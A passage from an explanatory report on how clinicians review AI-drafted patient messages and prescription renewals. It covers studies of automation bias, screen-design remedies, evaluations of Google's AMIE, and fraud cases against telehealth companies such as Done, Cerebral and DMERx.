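*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system through computer logs from October 2023 to August 2024. These professionals used 19.4 per cent of the AI-drafted replies. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12 to 20 per cent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found low use in real clinics and a nearly universal need for edits. However, adoption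 reached 58 per cent at one specialist hospital where staff do not work in English.

These figures suggest that clinicians don't send whatever is in front of them. But a clinician can often see at a glance that a reply is too long or sounds wrong, and can discard it with little effort. A wrong dose in a renewal looks much like a right one, and the clinician has to do something with the case. Edits are also weak evidence of careful checking, because someone can shorten a message and improve its tone without noticing a wrong dose. To judge whether the drafts were safe, a service would need to know how many faulty ones clinicians sent, which it can't learn by counting how many drafts they used.

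The time saved is modest and sometimes doesn't appear at all:

- At NYU, clinicians saved about 20 seconds, or 7 per cent, on each reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Reviewing and editing could offset the gain.
- At the specialist hospital, a reply took 157 seconds from a blank page and 153 seconds with a draft, a difference that could easily be chance.
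- At the New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that never received an answer. Clinicians therefore had more to read.

Correcting mistakes in AI drafts can use up the rest of the time saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI replies with real ones to estimate how much editing the drafts would need, but had not yet timed physicians editing them.

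If a draft's main appeal is speed, checking it has to take less time than writing it would have. A routine renewal takes little writing, so the software can save much time only by shortening the reading, which is the part that protects Glenn.

### One click and batch approval

Suppose approving a renewal takes one click, while refusing it takes 90 seconds because the clinician must choose a reason, write to the patient and assign someone to follow up. A clinician who refuses 20 of the day's 400 requests then spends half an hour on work that a colleague who approves everything avoids. This extra work can influence even careful clinicians' decisions in doubtful cases.

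Batch approval makes the difference larger. A clinician can select 20 renewals from a list and approve them with one click, but has to remove an unsafe one from the group and handle it separately. This might be reasonable if the clinician had already opened and judged each case and was only signing at the end. If the list shows only the patient's name, the drug and the software's recommendation, the clinician has seen almost nothing that could reveal a mistake. In Utah, it would also be hard to argue that the clinician had identified each patient's contraindications.

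The case against one-click and batch approval rests on reasoning and on research about defaults. Nobody seems to have measured how either affects errors in prescription review. A company could find out fairly cheaply by giving the same queue of prescriptions, containing known errors, to clinicians using different approval buttons. It might find that one-click approval itself does little harm, because careful clinicians check the prescription before they reach the button.

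Making it easier to refuse would be a simple improvement. With ready-made buttons for "ask the patient", "order a potassium test" and "send to a physician", refusing could take ten seconds instead of 90, and careful clinicians would lose less time than they do now.

### Information the clinician has to look for

Each scroll, tab or click needed to reach a piece of information makes the clinician less likely to see it. In the antibiotic experiment, clinicians rarely opened the AI's explanations. Reviewers might also rarely open Glenn's transcript if the screen opens on the software's note and puts the transcript behind a tab. Most reviewers would then see only the note, and they could not notice that it had left out his ibuprofen.

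*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a small design choice can matter in real virtual visits. In this case, the screen hid the AI's advice rather than the patient's answers. The study examined Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic that the Los Angeles health system runs with the technology company K Health. Patients answer an average of 25 questions in five minutes. The software combines their answers with their medical records, ranks possible diagnoses, and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

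The researchers studied 461 visits with 18 physicians in June and July 2024, mostly for coughs, urinary infections and similar complaints. The AI and the physician agreed on every part of the diagnosis and plan in 56.8 per cent of visits. Expert physicians then rated all the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

| Rating | AI's initial recommendation | Physician's final decision |
|---|---|---|
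| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The physicians had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and nobody knows how many did, so the study can't show that they looked at good advice and overruled it. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior authors, called this "the major uncertainty" of the study in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025).

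The meaning of almost every result depends on whether the physicians read the advice, which is unknown. If they read it, the study suggests that they often rejected good recommendations. If they never scrolled to it, the study only compares physicians with software, and the 56.8 per cent does not measure how often reviewers approved a recommendation. A service that does not record what the clinician saw can't tell these situations apart in its own data.

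By the researchers' weighted estimates from the ratings, the AI's advice was potentially harmful in about 13 visits, and the physician's decision was also potentially harmful in about eight of those. The physicians may have followed bad advice, or the cases may have been hard for both them and the AI. These estimates rest on very few cases. About 21 physician decisions were potentially harmful, and in about 12 of those visits the AI had recommended the best option, which would have been worth moving to the top of the screen.

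The AI's lead warrants caution because the experts knew which recommendations came from software, K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped rate the cases. The researchers also left out 133 visits in which the software withheld its recommendations because its estimate of the case's urgency was uncertain.

The physicians' strengths are at least as relevant to Glenn. Zeltzer and colleagues found that the physicians did better than the software when a patient said something on video that differed from the typed answers, and when they could see that a diagnosis was wrong. An asynchronous reviewer has no video call and so lacks the kind of evidence that let these physicians improve on the software.

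### Google's AMIE

The review screen in Glenn's example comes from a version of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). The designers kept the transcript in view on the screen. Vedadi and colleagues tested this setup on 60 simulated cases. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians interviewed the same patient actors and wrote their own notes. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview.

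The reviewers approved the AI's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3 per cent of cases, the same rate as for messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing an AI case took about 40 per cent less physician time than a complete consultation by text message, though the figure for consultations came from an earlier study. That saving is useful, but the reviews still took much longer than 72 seconds.

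The physicians worked hard at the review and often made changes they considered clinically important, but it is not clear that their work helped. Independent physicians who compared the diagnoses before and after editing found an improvement in about four of the 60 AI cases and a decline in 13. They also judged that the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3 per cent of cases.

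This result is weaker evidence against clinician review than it appears. The AI's leading diagnosis was already right in 81.7 per cent of cases, so reviewers had more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Many edits only shortened the AI's long notes, for example by removing the reasons for a diagnosis. The reviewers and the independent physicians may also have disagreed about what makes a good note. Edits tended to improve the AI's follow-up plans, and the researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected details the AI had made up. But the researchers did not add known errors, so the study provides no firm figure for how many bad plans a reviewer would stop.

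Two of the reviewers' complaints apply directly to telehealth. They found the work mentally demanding, which the researchers attribute partly to the length of the notes. They also wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. They couldn't ask even one quick question without arranging a follow-up consultation. If Glenn's clinician only wants to know whether he still takes ibuprofen, a full appointment is too much, and approving the prescription without asking may start to seem sensible.

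*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care practice. Each patient talked to the AI up to five days before an urgent care visit, while a physician watched live and could stop the conversation. No conversation had to be stopped, but the physicians interjected three times, once to correct the AI's claim that a patient's past surgery had not yet happened.

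The clinicians who saw these patients were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to review either. They were volunteers in a study at a teaching hospital, with one AI interview to read before a visit. A service can't assume that its clinicians will read something just because the software delivered it.

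A screen that shows only the AI's first diagnosis can also leave out the correct one. The AI's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56 per cent of cases, but its first seven choices included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent.

The Boston study did not test approval of an AI plan, because the clinicians saw their patients as usual and never saw the AI's treatment plan. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions a larger, ongoing nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US virtual-care company. That study may provide more evidence.

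### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can easily accept a computer's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions on 199 people recruited online, who had to replace an ingredient to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They also liked the designs less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort.

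In the game about prescribing for aliens, players who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed less of its poor advice when timed, but took 14 seconds longer per patient. At that rate, 400 renewals would take about 93 minutes longer.

There is less evidence about clinicians. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy improved. But all of them answered first, so the exercise can't show whether answering first protected them from bad advice.

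For a renewal, a service can hide the software's recommendation, but it can't sensibly hide that Glenn already takes 20 mg of lisinopril. A clinician asked to decide first will probably start from that prescription and reach the same answer. It might work better to leave the dose blank on the screen and require the clinician to enter the one Glenn mentioned in the interview. They would then have to find the line about 10 mg. Finding it would take a few seconds and would check the fact most likely to have changed.

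### A traffic light for bad advice

The team in Pakistan that found doctors trained in using AI did worse with flawed ChatGPT advice has since tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, who had also been trained in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

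Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also got a nudge, a change to the screen meant to influence behaviour without limiting choices. The nudge consisted of a line at the top showing how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and an accuracy rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

According to the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the colour depended on three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings:

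- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100 per cent
- green only if all three models were completely confident

A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green. The session lasted about 75 minutes, or more than 12 minutes a case. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group then scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

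Physicians given the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice was associated with a loss of about 14 points. The gain with the nudge was about half that size, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different things, so the nudge may not recover half the loss.

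The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with bad advice, it averaged about 15 points in those cases. But some of it could have come from physicians trusting good advice more when the light was green. The physicians got both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the general warning from that of the coloured light.

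This is still one of the few remedies tested in a randomised trial with doctors, and the evidence for it is firmer than for the confidence chart in the pharmacist trial. Its weakness for telehealth is that the light depends on other models detecting the error. The researchers deliberately wrote errors into the advice, and a language model may detect these more easily than its own natural mistakes, which similar models may share.

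For Glenn, the light would probably work if the transcript listed 10 mg and the prescription listed 20 mg, because all three models could read both and at least one would likely flag the difference. It would be much less reliable if his kidneys were failing and no kidney test result was on file. All three models could easily approve the renewal from the same incomplete record, and a green light would then make the clinician less likely to look for the test.

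The trial's generous timetable also matters, because a clinician with 12 minutes has time to reconsider when they see a red light. A clinician with 72 seconds may refuse everything red and approve everything green, which would in effect leave the decisions to the models.

### Requiring a reason

Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested the effect of asking clinicians to justify prescriptions in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), a study of 47 US practices that did not involve AI. When a clinician in one group prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that rarely needs one, the screen asked for a justification and put it in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record stated that no justification had been given. Inappropriate prescribing in this group fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent over 18 months.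 It also fell in practices without the prompts, from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent, so the prompts accounted for about seven percentage points of the drop.

That is a large effect from typing one sentence, and it occurred in ordinary practice. The prompt worked on a decision the clinician already knew was questionable, and the clinician could imagine someone reading the sentence and asking about the decision.

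A screen that requires a reason only when the clinician rejects the software's advice makes rejecting more work than approving, which can weaken checking. A service that wanted better checking would require a reason when the clinician approves a renewal despite a warning sign, such as a missing potassium result.

Asking clinicians for a written justification on every renewal would probably make the record look better without improving the checking. A clinician who has to justify 400 approvals will soon paste "stable, tolerating well" into all of them, and software could just as easily write the sentence.

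### Links to the patient's own words

To check the dose, the clinician now has to read a 600-word interview. If clicking "20 mg" in the draft showed the pharmacy record beside Glenn's remark about the new dose, the check would take a few seconds. Such links would fit FDA's advice that software should let professionals examine the basis of a recommendation. They could plausibly help clinicians catch more bad prescriptions, but no trial seems to have shown this.

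The nearest evidence is about explanations and comes from the experiment with 101 radiologists, who each read 20 real cases with CT or MRI images. Their accuracy improved most when the AI presented its answer as step-by-step reasoning, rather than in the other formats tested. The radiologists could compare each step with the image in front of them. If the images had been behind another tab, a persuasive explanation might have done as much harm as good.

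Links lead only to the sources the software selects. If it missed Glenn's remark, the link will lead only to the old pharmacy record, so a full transcript is a useful backup, preferably with every mention of a drug or dose highlighted. Links also can't lead to a kidney result that isn't on file.

### A slower path for high-risk drugs

The strictest screen design blocks certain prescriptions almost completely. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested this design in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), using prescriptions that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the blocking screen or usual practice.

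A block strong enough to stop careless prescriptions will also stop some correct ones. With the block in the trial, clinicians gave up the order in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 13.5 per cent under usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

Slowing the clinician down is less restrictive than blocking the order. Similarly, when Cedars-Sinai's software cannot determine with confidence whether a patient needs emergency department care, it suggests that the physician consider a referral but shows no other recommendations, so the physician has no ready-made plan to accept. This happened in 133 of the study's 639 visits with complete records, or about one in five.

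A renewal service could do the same for blood thinners, or for any patient with kidney disease. The software would collect the history and records but recommend nothing, and the clinician would fill in the prescription. This would remove the default recommendation in the cases where a wrong one does the most harm. Those cases would take longer, and the service would still depend on the software to recognise them. A patient whose kidney disease is not in the record would stay in the fast queue.

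### The price of more checking

These remedies all take time from the same shift. Suppose a service adds three of them to its queue of 400 renewals. The clinician decides first in every case, writes a reason in 40 doubtful ones, and spends an extra five minutes on each of 20 high-risk ones.

| Change | Extra time | Total per 400 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first, every case | 14 seconds each | 93 minutes |
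| Written reason, 40 cases | 30 seconds each | 20 minutes |
| Slower path, 20 cases | 5 minutes each | 100 minutes |

Together they add 213 minutes to an eight-hour day. In a shift of the same length, the clinician would get through about 277 renewals instead of 400, and the company would have to hire more clinicians or make patients wait. If the company kept the target at 400, the clinician would have to make up the time, most likely by reading less of each transcript.

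Clinicians will also look for ways around steps that annoy them. They can copy the old prescription when the screen asks them to decide first, paste the same reason into every box, and open a source document for a second because the software won't continue until they do. The Californian prescribers kept using their own judgement when they could change the default with one keystroke. A reviewer who has to complete four extra steps to approve an obviously safe renewal has much more reason to stop taking the steps seriously.

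Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation in all 400 cases takes about as much time as spending five extra minutes on each of the 20 riskiest. If the service can reliably identify those 20, it should spend the time on them, because five minutes is long enough to phone a patient or find a blood test. If it can't, having clinicians decide first gives some protection in dangerous cases that look routine. A service can only find out whether it identifies risky cases reliably by putting test cases into both the high-risk and routine queues and counting what its clinicians miss.

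## What investigations of telehealth companies have found

A telehealth company decides how long a visit lasts, what the screen shows and what it pays clinicians to do. Prosecutors and regulators have examined how some companies used that control, drawing on emails, pay records and time logs that researchers rarely see. Few of these cases involved software that gave medical advice. In most, the software only transmitted a request or an order that a patient or a salesperson had started, so the cases are better evidence of commercial pressure than of automation bias.

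| Case | What the software did | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Told clinicians that a patient wanted a refill | A jury convicted the founder and the former clinical president |
| Cerebral | Carried video visits; the company emailed clinicians about patients without stimulants | The company admitted the facts and avoided prosecution |
| DMERx | Generated complete orders, with false accounts of an examination | Juries convicted the chief executive and the owner |
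| Practice Fusion | Displayed treatment alerts that an opioid maker had paid for | The company admitted taking kickbacks from that maker; other claims remain allegations |
| UK Meds | Passed on patients' answers to a questionnaire | Some prescribers admitted failings, and the regulator imposed sanctions |

### Done's 30-second refills

Done Global, a California company, sold monthly subscriptions to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), mainly with Adderall, a schedule II stimulant. In November 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs and to commit health care fraud. In July 2026 they received prison sentences of six and two years respectively, according to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026).

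The telehealth company Done limited first visits to half the length of a typical examination, or 30 minutes according to the law firm Mintz's list of the allegations. Clinicians who would not go along with the scheme lost their jobs or were not hired, and those who stayed could not discharge patients. In DEA's *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced* (2026), an investigator says the executives also concealed critical information from clinicians during rushed appointments.

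After the first visit, an "auto-refill" feature generated a message that the patient wanted more of the drug, and a prescriber signed the refill based on that message. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescribers kept authorising refills while patients were under involuntary psychiatric holds and after patients had died.

Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed an Adderall prescription every 30 seconds. Brody prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 patients he had never evaluated, an average of 60 pills each. He said that a refill took him 30 seconds because he never checked the records. At that pace, one refill for each patient would have taken him about 55 hours.

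The message Brody received contained a patient's refill request but no advice on whether a refill was safe. This was not automation bias, because he had no medical advice to trust too much. A better screen would have done little to help, since he had decided not to open the record.

Parents warned Done that their children had bipolar disorder or psychosis that the stimulants could worsen, and national pharmacy chains began blocking its prescriptions. The founder then set up a second company to get around the blocks. Pharmacies see prescriptions from many of a service's clinicians, so they can spot patterns that a single reviewer would miss.

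The convictions prove the crimes charged, but details such as the $60,000 come from the prosecutors' account of the evidence. A grand jury also indicted the company, according to the Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*, but an indictment is only an accusation. How prosecutors built the case may matter most to other companies. AGG's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that prosecutors may use subscriptions, automated refills, pay arrangements and limits on visits as evidence of what executives knew.

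### Cerebral's prescribing targets

Cerebral, an online mental health company, admitted in November 2024 that it had set targets for prescribing. The Department of Justice (2024) agreed not to prosecute, and the company forfeited about $3.65 million. Because Cerebral accepted the statement of facts as true, those facts are more reliable than a prosecutor's summary of a contested trial.

In 2021 the chief executive wanted 95 per cent of first visits by patients on medication plans to end in a prescription, and called this the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY". The target had no basis in medical research and was set without regard to whether the patient needed a drug. Supervisors questioned clinicians who left more than 20 per cent of new patients without a prescription, and could issue disciplinary flags. From January 2022 supervisors could also earn bonuses for raising the prescription rate, though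 only two received one, of $1,500 each.

The campaign to raise prescribing failed. The share of first visits that ended in a prescription fell from about 90 per cent in March 2021 to 83 per cent in December, and it did not recover. Some clinicians asked whether the target amounted to "pill pushing". They saw patients live for 30 minutes, and many continued to refuse to prescribe.

A second campaign seems to have worked better. Cerebral had found that ADHD patients were more likely to keep their subscriptions if they got a controlled drug. Between December 2021 and February 2022, it emailed more than 500 clinicians and flagged over 1,700 charts for another look, as part of a drive to give stimulants to nearly all patients who had ADHD and no other condition. In one month it flagged 800 patients and, by its own count, 240 received medication they would not otherwise have had.

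That count had no comparison group, so some of the 240 might have started a drug anyway. Stimulants are also usually the first treatment for adults with uncomplicated ADHD, so some of the changes may have been improvements. But a target of "near 100%" leaves little room for a clinician to refuse. A renewal service could put similar pressure on Glenn's clinician by questioning every refusal and no approvals.

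Cerebral's pay records show that most clinicians got $35 to $45 a visit, which rewarded speed but paid as much for a refusal as for a prescription. Nurses who covered for absent clinicians were instead paid $10 for each prescription of an ordinary drug and $25 for each prescription of a controlled one. They earned nothing for a refusal, however much work it took, so they had a financial incentive to prescribe.

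Until 2022, patients who did not get the controlled drug they wanted could also ask for another clinician. If each clinician independently refuses an unsafe request 80 per cent of the time, a patient who asks three of them has a 49 per cent chance of getting the drug. A service that passes refused requests to another clinician without the reasons for the refusal can undo most of the benefit of careful review.

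### Orders prepared for a signature

The closest parallel to a pre-filled prescription in the court records is the doctor's order used in fraud cases about braces and genetic tests. Telemarketers persuaded elderly people to accept a product, and a company prepared a doctor's order for it. The company paid a doctor to sign the order, then sold it to a supplier or laboratory, which billed Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

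DMERx, an internet platform, was the largest of these schemes, with more than $1 billion in bills. Its software produced orders stating that a doctor had examined the patient. One order stated that a doctor had given an undercover agent tests that can only be done in person, though the doctor had never spoken to the agent (Department of Justice, *Owner of Health Care Software Company Convicted*). The chief executive, Gary Cox, received 15 years in prison (Department of Justice, *CEO of Health Care Software Company Sentenced for $1B Fraud Conspiracy*). The owner, Brett Blackman, received 19 years in October 2026 (Frizzell, 2026, *Johnson County man sentenced to 19 years in prison*).

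The conspirators also removed from the paperwork what one of them called "dangerous words" that might prompt Medicare to audit the suppliers. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, they wrote varied narratives, which the system inserted at random into the chart notes so that the orders would not look alike. An auditor who looked for careless approval by searching for identical notes, a reasonable method, would have missed these orders.

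The best timing evidence comes from the trial of David Becerril, a physician who signed brace orders prepared by another company, Real Time Physicians. The Department of Justice's *Coeur d'Alene Physician Found Guilty in Telemarketing Medicare Fraud Conspiracy* reports that he looked at each order for an average of 26 seconds and never declined one. The department had said earlier that the indictment alleged reviews as short as 11 seconds. Some of the patients were dead, and others were missing the limb the brace was meant for. Because Real Time wrote the paperwork, reading it more slowly might not have revealed a missing limb, but calling the patient would have.

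Becerril earned $20 an order and more than $37,000 in total, which implies about 1,850 orders. At 26 seconds each, those orders would take about 13 hours, which works out to nearly $2,800 an hour. HHS-OIG (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in July 2026.

Reviews could be hurried even when the physician spoke with the patient. A physician named Toya spoke by telephone to undercover agents posing as five patients, for less than a minute each, and prescribed several braces. The Department of Justice reports that a jury convicted her of health care fraud.

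Several other cases followed the same pattern, with different degrees of proof:

- Daphne Jenkins, a nurse practitioner, went to prison after signing orders that telemarketers had filled in, often without reading them, according to JD Supra.
- Oluwatobi Yerokun, a physician, pleaded guilty over orders for 2,184 patients. In many cases less than a minute passed between opening the patient's information and signing, as Becker's ASC's *Missouri physician guilty of rubber stamping orders for 2,184 Medicare, Medicaid patients* reports.
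- A physician named Case paid $95,000 to settle allegations about a company that sent doctors recorded sales calls with pre-filled prescriptions, the Department of Justice announced.
- Prosecutors charged Renita Brown, a physician, with signing over 7,800 orders for braces that someone else had selected, according to the Department of Justice.

In these cases the sale came first and the diagnosis was written to fit it, so none of the software recommended a treatment on medical grounds. The convicted clinicians were also committing fraud, so their times are a poor guide to how long an honest clinician would spend on Glenn's renewal. The cases are still relevant because of the arrangement, in which the clinician receives a finished order and gets paid only for signing it.

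### Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts

The Practice Fusion case shows how a company can influence clinicians who are trying to do their job properly. The company made medical-records software and, according to the law firm Dorsey (2020), supported itself through drug advertising instead of software sales. In January 2020 it admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

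The government also alleged 13 other deals of this kind. It said drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind an alert and the criteria that triggered it, and sometimes drafted the wording. Practice Fusion settled those claims without a finding of liability. According to Dorsey, prosecutors described the pain alerts in the criminal charge as inconsistent with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

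Here the software did give medical advice, and a doctor could follow it in good faith. Checking the reasons for the alert would have offered limited protection if a sponsor had picked the guideline behind them. FDA's test for decision support leaves this gap because it relies on the professional's ability to review the basis of a recommendation. Glenn's clinician would face a similar problem if the renewal service earned money from a pharmacy or manufacturer and the software favoured longer supplies.

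The effect on patients is uncertain. Clinicians wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but they would have written some of them anyway. The settlement requires an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it. This is more practical than expecting each doctor to detect the sponsor's influence during a visit.

### Questionnaire prescribing in Britain

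The British disciplinary cases are closer to asynchronous telehealth than the American brace cases because they involve drugs, real patients and prescribers working through a queue of forms. UK Meds, an online service, used pharmacist prescribers. According to the GPhC, one of them admitted approving about 35,824 prescriptions in roughly ten months for drugs that were high-risk or needed monitoring. The GPhC also alleged that a pharmacist who was for a time the company's clinical lead had prescribed from questionnaires 62,689 times.

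In another case, the GPhC put the total at about 36,312 prescriptions in just under six months, including about 5,070 for high-risk drugs. That averages about 200 a day with no days off. In an eight-hour day, each request would get 2.4 minutes, twice as long as the 72 seconds in Glenn's queue. In what appears to be the same case, the pharmacist admitted to the GPhC failing to get adequate information about patients' health and relying mainly on the questionnaire. The time spent on each request was not the main charge, and more time with the questionnaire would not have given the prescriber the patient's medical record.

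Other prescribers worked faster. Chemist + Druggist's *‘Every 21 seconds’* reports that the regulator removed a prescriber from the register after the prescriber had issued tens of thousands of prescriptions based on questionnaires and a patient had died.

The case of Samnani, a UK Meds pharmacist whom the regulator suspended over more than 70,000 prescriptions, depended partly on what the screen had shown. Samnani approved 100 tablets of codeine, an opioid, for a patient who had ordered the drug before. Pharmacy Business reports that Samnani denied having seen the earlier orders. The committee had no record of the screen that could have settled the question, so it decided years later, on the balance of probabilities, that the order history had appeared on the patient's profile.

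AusDoc's *Medical regulator slams ‘inappropriate’ online pharmacy model* reports that a tribunal also suspended two general practitioners (GPs) for reckless opioid prescribing at White Pharmacy and called the service's reliance on patients' own accounts a "flawed operating system". Pulse Today reports that complaints came from the patients' regular GPs, who had found out about the opioids. Mistakes are less likely to be discovered when prescribers never contact a patient's GP.

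A comparable case comes from American health insurance. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that physicians at the insurer Cigna had signed batches of claim denials selected by software. The physicians reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process used simple sorting technology to speed up payment and applied to care patients had already received.

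### Test purchases and the current market

Researchers who pose as patients can test companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. They also know beforehand what the clinician should decide, which prosecutors have to work out afterward.

Two studies of telehealth companies reached nearly opposite results. For *A Study of Telecontraception*, Jain, Schwarz and Mehrotra (2019) sent invented patients, some with conditions that make certain pills dangerous, to nine online contraception services in California. The services followed federal guidelines about 93 per cent of the time. For *Guideline-Discordant Care Among Direct-to-Consumer Testosterone Therapy Platforms*, Dubin and colleagues (2022) tested seven services using a 34-year-old man who had a normal testosterone level and wanted to have children. Six of them offered him testosterone treatment, which can suppress sperm production.

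The difference probably has more to do with the product than with the technology. A form can ask a woman whether she smokes or has had a blood clot, and a yes is enough to decide. A clinic that sells little except testosterone loses a customer when it finds a normal level. In the testosterone study, the blood result was available and weighed against treatment, whereas the problem for Glenn might be a missing blood test. Both studies are small and predate the surge in demand for weight-loss injections and the current AI interviews.

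*The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026), a TIME investigation, describes hundreds of websites, perhaps thousands, that sell drugs for one condition or another. A customer fills in a short form, and a clinician whom the customer will never meet reviews it within minutes or hours. The prescription often renews automatically. An entrepreneur needs no medical training to start such a site, because other companies supply the doctors and pharmacies, and one founder opened his first at 18.

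Chad Wittekind, who treats older patients in Ohio, told Semuels about a patient who obtained a weight-loss drug online with a body mass index of 18.7, far too thin to qualify. Another patient had unexplained changes in blood pressure. After many questions and appointments, Wittekind traced them to an erectile dysfunction drug from a website, which the patient had been too embarrassed to mention. Glenn could leave the same drug out of his interview, and his clinician would then judge his blood pressure treatment without knowing about it.

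These are all patients of one clinician, Wittekind, who naturally sees the people for whom something went wrong. Semuels also acknowledges that telehealth has helped people who struggle to find a doctor or to discuss a condition in person.

### How common approval without review is

The court and regulatory cases prove that clinicians have approved large numbers of prescriptions without reviewing them, over long periods. They are also good evidence that incentives produced this behaviour, because managers at Done and Cerebral stated their aims in writing. They can't show how often it happens at other companies, because investigators pick companies where something already looks wrong and prosecutors take the cases they expect to win.

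Counts of investigations don't show how common hurried approval is. Chemist + Druggist's *GPhC scrutinises 187 fitness-to-practise cases linked to 83 online pharmacies* indicates the regulator's workload, but calculating a rate would require the number of prescribers and prescriptions. Several cases can also come from one company, as they did at UK Meds. A lack of complaints is weak evidence of careful review, because most requests are safe to approve even if nobody reads them.

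### Comparisons with office care

Studies of ordinary services are more reassuring. *A Comparison of Care at E-visits and Physician Office Visits for Sinusitis and Urinary Tract Infection* (Mehrotra, Paone and colleagues, 2013) compared online questionnaire visits with office visits at four US primary care practices. Patients were no more likely to need a follow-up visit after an online visit than after an office visit, which suggests that few got worse because they were treated online.

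The same study also found that doctors prescribed antibiotics in 99 per cent of online visits for urinary infections, compared with 49 per cent of office visits. They ordered a relevant test in 8 per cent of the online visits and 51 per cent of the office visits. Some of the gap may reflect which patients chose to go online. But a doctor who can't easily get a urine sample has reason to treat without one, much as Glenn's clinician may renew without a potassium result. The follow-up rate would not reveal the extra antibiotics, because a patient who takes an unnecessary one usually recovers and doesn't come back.

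Munger, Stoddard and colleagues compared an online service for erectile dysfunction drugs with an ordinary clinic in *Safety of Prescribing PDE-5 Inhibitors via e-Medicine vs Traditional Medicine* (2008) and found similar safety. These drugs suit prescribing by questionnaire because the main danger comes from a short list of other medicines and heart conditions that a form can ask about.

These results count against the view that a clinician must see or speak to the patient for every prescription. They apply best to services that treat a narrow set of conditions and have clear reasons to refuse a prescription. The doctors in the 2013 study also worked for practices that patients could return to, and had less to gain from a quick approval than a prescriber paid per approval. Wittman and colleagues' comparison of children's virtual visits also suggests that the type of practice matters, since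 commercial services prescribed more antibiotics than primary care clinicians working online.

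## How an audit can tell careful review from automatic approval

Prosecutors proved that some clinicians had approved orders without reading them, but only after this had gone on for years, and with evidence from pay records, emails and undercover agents. A service or regulator that wants to find out sooner has to audit reviews as they happen. It usually has the agreement rate, which is the share of software recommendations that the reviewing clinician approves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Doctronic to report this rate every month. A high rate may mean that clinicians are checking carefully and the software is good, or that they are approving poor recommendations with hardly any check.

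### Two services that both report 91 per cent

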